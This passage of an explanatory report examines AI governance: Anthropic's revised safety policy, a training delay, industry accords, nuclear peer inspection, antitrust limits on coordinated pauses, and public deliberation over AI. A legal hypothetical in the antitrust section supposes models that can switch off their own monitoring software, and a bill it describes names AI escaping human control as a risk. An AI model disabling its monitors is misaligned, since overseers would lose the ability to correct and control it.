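| **If safeguards fall short** | Anthropic implies that it will pause training and release | No promise to pause |
| **Stronger safeguards for future models** | Anthropic commits to them, subject to the escape clause | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry, and adopts them if others do or if it has a clear lead |
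| **AI that automates AI research** | Anthropic must make the case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | The threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises to make that case |
| **Public information** | Reports on individual models | Overall risk reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

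Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The think tank RAND had concluded that the strongest level of protection against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

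The main argument was that if Anthropic slowed down and its rivals did not, it would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research and leave less careful companies in the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

These are real problems, and the one-round game supports the central argument. In the repeated game, though, who moves first matters. Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not follow, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do. Two companies following the old rule would both be careful, but under the new rule they could wait for each other indefinitely, unless one took a clear lead or found a safeguard cheap enough for the other to copy.

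Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, first reacted badly to the change but came to see it more favourably. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report explaining why it went ahead will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. If only collective action can solve the problem, they think Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

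Their complaint about checking matters just as much for a norm. Anthropic chooses its own goals and judges its own progress. It must seek outside review of a risk report only if the model could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams and the company judges that it has cut a significant amount from the published version. Anthropic says it is already testing outside review, although its models did not require it in February.

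Even so, Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic openly retreat from its promise to pause than make one it would not honour. Had Anthropic kept the escape clause and used it, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. That is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but the first and most influential promise to pause still lasted only until the company expected the downsides of keeping it to be too great. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gave no threshold by which outsiders could tell when that had happened.

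### The race to the top

Anthropic's old policy was partly meant to start the race to the top, in which Amodei hopes "market-like forces" will spread responsible practices. His best example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

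Losing researchers is a plausible way for a company to be punished without its rivals racing against it, because a company that loses several scarce researchers for the same reason has a strong incentive to change. Safety frameworks spread quickly after September 2023, and software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons has also spread, which is some evidence that companies copy each other. Anthropic claims credit for encouraging both, but other companies also faced pressure from governments and the public.

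Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz bases his objection on that concession. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both, one towards better safety practices and the other to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so rivals that copied them perfectly would still be in danger. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. He likes the recruitment story but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turned down.

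Karpf objects to the leading company setting the pace, and adds that Anthropic can revise Amodei's proposals whenever they become inconvenient. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but doubts that good intentions will prevail over commercial ambition. The February change is some reason to share that doubt. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators working inside AI companies and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because governments require them to, and Karpf expects companies to capture monitors who lack government backing.

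The record fits a limited version of Amodei's theory. Companies copied practices that were visible and fairly cheap, and Anthropic says the safeguards it introduced in 2025 came at a reasonable cost. The theory fits expensive promises much less well. Rivals did not match the stronger safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models, and Anthropic then stopped promising to adopt them alone. A company that others imitate can also lead them to lower their standards, as Williams and Freund fear.

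### How much does a six-week delay achieve?

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, a greater sacrifice than publishing a policy. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution, not a response to a security incident, and that the company would extend it if needed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

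The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland reports a median estimate of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can continue their other research, including looking for better training methods to use when the run begins in January.

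Both views can be right, because a model that comes out six weeks late can lose customers even if the underlying research has hardly slowed. The estimate also leaves out the direct benefit of the extra time, which could be worth far more than two or three days if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious weakness in its security or training.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates how much such waits would delay two milestones if companies kept to them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

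| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

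In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85, when he wants the car to stop. Even someone who prefers slowing down to stopping could doubt that a short wait by one company will change what its rivals do, since Anthropic has not made any further restraint conditional on theirs.

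### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and ten signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The details of the Paris Call below come from The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
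| **Signers** | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI, with President Trump | Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada |
| **Main promises** | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by independent board members | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents |
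| **Deadlines** | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| **Penalty for a breach** | None | None reported, and no common risk limit to breach |

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with a White House task force in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of the year, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January, it must have minimum standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

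These deadlines make part of the Accord easy to monitor, because everyone will know in January whether a company has named an auditor. It will be much harder to tell whether the controls work, since a company could meet every deadline with a weak internal standard and a friendly auditor.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing a date. They would still risk embarrassment, and perhaps the anger of a president who put his name to the agreement. The signers also accept in the Accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which gives them some reason to show that self-policing works. Amodei told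 reporters that the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Paris Call has weaker wording, since it lets each company decide when outside testing is appropriate. Its most useful promise may be to share alerts, because companies that hear quickly about a rival's accident can check their own systems for the same fault. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. The Accord covers Google and Meta but not Microsoft, Amazon or China's developers. Neither agreement includes a way to respond to companies that stay outside and gain from the others' restraint.

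### How nuclear operators police each other

The US nuclear industry has a much stronger arrangement. The companies that run the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, regularly inspect and grade every commercial nuclear plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with the others. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute, describes how much executives dislike appearing near the bottom in front of their peers.

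A poor grade can also raise an operator's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law gives operators another financial reason to watch each other, equivalent to a shared downside in the two-company game. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator must contribute, by more than $100 million per reactor if necessary.

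INPO's peer pressure is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to license plants and close them. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure was not enough until the commission used that power. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed for years to fix problems that INPO had criticised. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a damning report on its management, and top executives soon left.

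US plants became much more reliable in the 1980s and 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to separate their effects. Both still missed serious problems. In 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that, over several years, acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

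AI companies have only fragments of this system.

| | US nuclear operators | AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Peer inspection** | Staff from other plants take part in regular inspections | None, though some companies admit outside evaluators and the Accord's signers have promised to hire auditors |
| **Common grades** | Chief executives see how all plants compare | No shared grade, and safety frameworks with different thresholds |
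| **Insurance** | Grades affect premiums, and all operators help pay for a major accident | Neither the Accord nor the frameworks link premiums to a safety grade |
| **Regulator** | A federal agency licenses plants and can close them | No federal agency licenses models for safety, though California and the EU enforce narrower duties |

Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange in AI. When the nuclear companies founded INPO, most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so an engineer could help another plant without hurting their own employer's business. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn secrets worth billions of dollars. The companies could instead hire neutral inspectors, or limit visits to security and incident handling, where sharing knowledge gives away less of a competitive advantage.

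AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear of a common disaster, since a catastrophe caused by one of them could bring harsh rules for all. But a smaller accident might send the careless company's customers to its rivals, which would then have less reason to help prevent it. The Accord's signers have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings are the industry's closest equivalent to INPO, though nuclear operators founded INPO when a regulator could already shut them down.

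## Does competition law let rival AI companies slow down together?

If AI companies agreed to slow down together, they would be agreeing to hold back their products, which US competition law (usually called antitrust law) normally forbids. Nuclear operators, by contrast, can inspect each other's plants without selling less electricity. An AI company may legally slow down alone, but it could lose its place to a rival. In September 2026, Amodei asked for an exemption that would let competitors coordinate a slower pace, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

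### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as a better or cheaper product. But a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are so rarely harmless that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se.

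For example, if two makers of insulin pumps agreed to share safety test results, a court would weigh the agreement's effects on competition. If they agreed to each make 20% fewer pumps, they would probably lose in court, whatever their reasons.

A pause looks a lot like the second agreement. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no stronger models for six months, customers would have less to choose from, and each company could keep charging for its current models without fear of being overtaken. Felstead notes that courts sometimes relax the per se rule when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when rivals must cooperate for the product to exist, as sports teams must agree on rules before they can sell matches. AI companies could plausibly argue that a safety pause is new to the courts, but the second exception would be harder to claim because they already sell models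 without such cooperation.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can also sue, as can customers and competitors, who collect three times their losses if they win.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless work that endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

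AI companies would have to defend a pause with much the same argument, that competition makes them careless, so they could lose even if a court agreed to weigh the effects. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who bought nothing. That might make a court more lenient. But harm to outsiders is hard to count under a test that compares effects on competition. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns that if safety could excuse a restraint, companies would soon offer many other social goals as excuses.

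### A pause in five steps

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead uses as a test case for competition law. Suppose evaluators test company A's new model for dangerous capabilities and find that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Company A stops training the model, stops developing and deploying similar ones, and withholds related research. Companies B and C learn that the model failed the test and pause their own work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and put safeguards in place. The companies resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

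This is narrower than the general slowdown Amodei wants, because it halts only certain models and ends once a set condition is met. That should make it easier to defend, but the legal risk also depends on how the companies commit to it.

| How the companies pause | What each promises | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| By their own choice | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
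| Through separate contracts with a common auditor | To let the auditor test its models, and to pause certain work when its own or another company's model fails | Uncertain, because one company's failure stops another's work |
| Under one joint agreement | To commission outside tests, tell the others about failures, and pause | High, because a court could treat the agreement as an output limit and condemn it without weighing the reasons |

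Companies that each decide independently to pause are fairly safe, even if they all do so in the same week, because similar behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. The law is less clear about public offers to pause if others do. Anthropic made such an offer in 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, though it has mostly used this power against companies that hinted at raising prices.

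OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to agree to the help.

Separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend than a joint agreement, especially if the auditor is independent and its tests leave little room for discretion. But they are not a reliable way around the law. Toy makers each promised Toys "R" Us to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, on the understanding that their rivals would too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had in effect agreed with one another. An AI company that would sign with an auditor only if its rivals signed could face the same argument.

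### What makes a pause work also helps prove an agreement

In the repeated two-company game, the companies stay careful only if each can detect cheating and make it unprofitable. A real pause needs similar features, and each would help a plaintiff in court. With a written commitment, rivals know what to expect, but the document also records the terms of the deal. Notices about failed tests show that the companies communicated, audits show that they checked on each other, and penalties for leaving show that the promise was binding.

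The companies could reduce the legal risk by leaving these terms out. They might announce vague intentions and not discuss them with each other, but then none could be confident that the others had stopped. An antitrust lawyer might well advise a company to remove terms that its safety team considers essential.

### Guidance and review letters

The Justice Department and the FTC could publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, as outdated and did not replace them. On 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*. Several organisations used the inquiry to ask for clearer rules on AI safety. By early August the agencies had still issued no guidance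 on AI security collaboration, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In mid-November most of the Chamber's experts still said such guidance would be useful.

Restoring the old guidelines would do little for a pause. Their protection for joint research applied when at least three comparable research efforts remained outside the collaboration. A pause works best when every frontier developer joins, but the more developers joined, the less likely the pause would be to qualify. In new guidance, the agencies could explain when they would weigh a pause's effects instead of treating it as illegal per se. They can usually write guidance faster than Congress can pass a law, and they can revise it as AI changes. But guidance does not bind courts, and it would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

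Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A reply often takes months, which is too slow when a dangerous capability has just appeared. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly answered several requests from medical suppliers that wanted to work together on protective equipment. Singh notes in the competition-policy publication ProMarket that such a letter makes enforcement much less likely but does not rule it out. The letter also does not prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

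The delay would matter less if companies submitted a standing plan before any model failed a test. They could describe the auditor, the tests and the conditions for ending a pause, and get an answer while there was still time to make changes. The department might refuse to approve the plan, but a refusal would at least show the companies and Congress where the legal obstacle lies.

### A safe harbour from Congress

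A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct meeting certain conditions. US law already has one for joint research. Courts must weigh a project's effects, and companies that notify the government of the project face only ordinary damages. But this law excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. A 2015 law also protects companies that share information about cybersecurity threats, but it was not written for AI pauses.

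The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July by two senators and two representatives, would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce certain security risks. These include AI helping to make biological weapons, escaping human control, or improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of such harms. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed limits.

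Suppose A and B find that their newest models can switch off the software that monitors them. They notify the department and halt training for 90 days without waiting for approval, which the bill allows. A customer then sues, claiming that the halt kept prices high. To use the safe harbour, the companies must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. Other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did. An email from B's finance chief welcoming the chance to keep prices up could therefore ruin the defence.

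Even if A and B prove their good faith, the Justice Department could ask a court to end the pause by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase security risks overall. For instance, the department might argue that the pause would let a less careful developer take the lead.

These safeguards are substantial, but the bill would also keep the companies' notices secret. Secrecy would protect sensitive details about dangerous models, but it would make it harder for customers and the public to learn that a pause existed or judge the reasons for it. A public summary without the technical details would reduce this problem.

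The bill's supporters have other aims besides slowing AI. In a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), one of its sponsors says that America must not lose the AI race and that companies must be able to defend their technology against China. A law meant partly to help American companies stay ahead could also let them slow down. Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Legislation can take a long time even when the agencies support the idea. They endorsed the sharing of cybersecurity information in April 2014, and Congress passed a safe harbour for it 20 months later.

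### Replacing the agreement with a legal duty

If a law required every developer to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, companies would not need to make an agreement with each other or persuade every rival to sign it. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, but also the least likely in the near future.

Companies can lobby for such a law together. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint lobbying, even for a law that would restrict competition. But encouragement from officials does not exempt an agreement from the Act. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had tacitly approved their scheme to support prices. A president's endorsement, like the one given to the White House Accord, would therefore not by itself make an agreed pause lawful.

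### Who would an exemption serve?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that he was personally "deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption and new regulation at the same time. He thinks the regulation would protect established companies from newcomers. An exemption could then let those companies compete less with each other. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

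This suspicion has a historical basis. In 1969 the Justice Department accused US carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as cover for delaying the technology's introduction. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. One of the Chamber's experts warns that some industries have set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Singh sees a risk of this in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations early access to its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Members such as Google could secure their products before smaller competitors could. The project may still have made the internet safer, but a safety measure like this can also give its participants a commercial advantage.

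Most of the Chamber's experts think existing law can distinguish genuine safety work from collusion, perhaps with some guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts or say how many there were, so this is weak evidence of what antitrust specialists in general think. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

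Supporters of a safe harbour reply that uncertainty can stop cooperation even when a court would eventually allow it. In the two-company game, a dependable agreement to be careful raises each company's payoff from 3 to 6. Suppose losing an antitrust case would cost a company 12, which is damages of 4 tripled by the court. The expected damages are then smaller than the gain of 3 only if the chance of losing is below 25%. A company whose lawyers cannot tell whether the chance is 10% or 40% may decide not to sign. If guidance convinced them that it was 10%, the agreement would become worthwhile without any change in the law.

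Some evidence suggests that companies do hold back for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. The members had a strong commercial reason to stop this, so indifference is unlikely to explain their silence. The *Just Security* article uses the example to argue for the safe harbour, though its authors had advised the bill's sponsors.

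The example is much weaker evidence of whether companies would pause if the law allowed it. They lose money when rivals copy their models, but they could also lose money by pausing. Some safety cooperation has gone ahead without an exemption. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and the Forum's members have an arrangement for sharing safety information.

The critics have a fairly strong case on sharing test results and incident reports, because this work need not limit output and clear guidance might be enough. An agreed pause does limit output, and guidance cannot protect the companies from private lawsuits over it. If Congress wants companies to be able to pause together, it will probably have to legislate. One of the Chamber's experts would rather regulate AI development in advance than exempt the companies. A legal duty to pause would both fit that view and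 solve the antitrust problem, whereas a safe harbour would let the companies decide whether and when to slow down.

### How EU law treats similar agreements

EU competition law also forbids agreements between rivals to limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The EU does encourage joint research, but partly because it can bring new products to market sooner (2023 regulation, quoted by Felstead), and a pause would delay them.

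EU law is more flexible in one respect, since even a serious restriction can be lawful if it meets four conditions. The restriction must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted lower electricity bills and reduced pollution as benefits.

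AI companies could argue that a short, narrow pause would bring similar benefits. But a prevented catastrophe would be harder to prove than a washing machine's electricity savings, and much of the benefit would go to people who were not the companies' customers. Even with a US exemption, a pause that affected European customers would have to comply with EU law.

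## Can public deliberation steer AI developers?

A legal exemption for agreed pauses would still leave AI companies to decide when to slow down. Public deliberation could give ordinary people a say in that decision by having them study the question together and recommend an answer. Governments have used the method for decades on subjects from electoral reform to abortion, as Siu (2025) notes in *Let the Public Govern AI*. AI companies have tried it since 2022, but have mostly asked how a chatbot should behave and hardly ever how fast they should build stronger ones.

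### How a citizens' assembly works

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection process. The national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those volunteered for all four days. The organisers then chose participants through a lottery weighted towards volunteers from under-represented groups. University graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group.

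A lottery can choose only among people who volunteer, and one in 40 of those who received a letter volunteered. The members may therefore have differed from their neighbours in ways the organisers couldn't correct for, such as their interest in politics.

On the first weekend, the members questioned AI specialists and met two members of parliament, then discussed in small groups which issues mattered most. On the second weekend, they chose five issues and drafted proposals, editing the wording together and voting where they disagreed. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent audit body, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The tax or levy would directly change what is profitable for a company. But the proposals are only advice, which EPFL hopes will inform political debate.

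Whoever sets an assembly's question has a lot of influence over its recommendations. In spring 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County, near Seattle, met for three weekends to advise on their local government's use of AI. Some wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept returning to what the county controls, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). A few members wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. The county kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the employees they were writing rules for.

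The voting rule matters too. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted. The county council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but it had promised only to consider the recommendations.

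### Behaviour or business decisions?

Suppose a public panel tells two rival companies that their chatbots should always say they are machines. Both can comply at little expense and keep racing. In the two-company game, a company that rushes while its rival is careful still gets a payoff of 8. If the panel could delay an unsafe release, that payoff would fall. Decisions about release dates, the pace of development, investment and profit therefore affect incentives much more directly than most decisions about a model's behaviour. There are exceptions, such as a rule against encouraging emotional dependence, which could drive away some of a company's most devoted users.

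Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that the moral case for sharing a decision is strongest when it affects outsiders, they cannot easily avoid the effects, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble. The release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon meets all three conditions, but a chatbot's tone usually doesn't, because a user who dislikes it can often switch to another chatbot. The paper's own examples of decisions that might qualify include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release and the incentives that influential AI companies adopt for themselves.

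### Turning public statements into training

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write principles for a language model. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles for judging answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they replaced the company's list with the public's.

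They recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial run without that filter had produced poor data. Participants voted online on one another's statements, and each had to vote at least 30 times before adding a statement. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as reporting crimes, leaving 275 statements.

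Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, 80% of all participants agree with it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. If 86% of both groups agree with another statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would get in.

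*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the scores reduces the problem, but it protects only a minority large and distinctive enough to form its own group. If blind users made up 3% of both groups, their objections would barely change the score.

The researchers next merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model compares pairs of possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The chatbot learns from thousands of these choices which kind of answer to give. The researchers trained a second model in the same way with Anthropic's constitution, so any systematic difference between the two should come from the principles.

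About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles did about as well as the other model in mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two were. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

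The model also declined political questions more often, and its answers matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which need not share their views, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that this was still untested. The constitution also gave no guidance on conflicts between principles.

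The experiment shows that a model can be trained on public input without becoming noticeably less capable, but it had little effect on Anthropic's products. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one of the public's clauses in training a model it released. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which a small internal team had written with help from outside experts and the model itself. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore complains that Anthropic did not consult the millions of people who use the model.

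### OpenAI's grants and its survey

OpenAI began by paying others to develop methods, giving $100,000 to each of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. In *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI reports that one team produced guidelines with more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering, and majority voting overrode them. Many teams found that opinions shifted often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI.

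OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, says it never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is only rough evidence of support for the Model Spec, because participants never read it and the AI model had been trained on human preference data.

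OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They reasoned that people judging one answer at a time may overlook dangers to society, such as political persuasion aimed at millions of users. The concern is sensible, but in a deliberative process OpenAI could have raised it with the participants and asked them again. In this survey, the participants did not talk to one another and had no chance to approve the final wording.

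### Forums for companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs deliberative polls for companies, which resemble citizens' assemblies. A representative sample reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers a survey. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in one for Meta on bullying in virtual reality. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) analyses the forums Meta then held on generative AI. According to the news site Democracy Technologies, participants discussed which principles should guide chatbots when they give advice and help people deal with others. Siu, who helps run the Stanford lab, says people accepted many uses of AI as long as companies kept them properly informed.

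In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a joint forum for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, where 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Academics and non-profits checked the briefings for balance. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks but became more open to doing so if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

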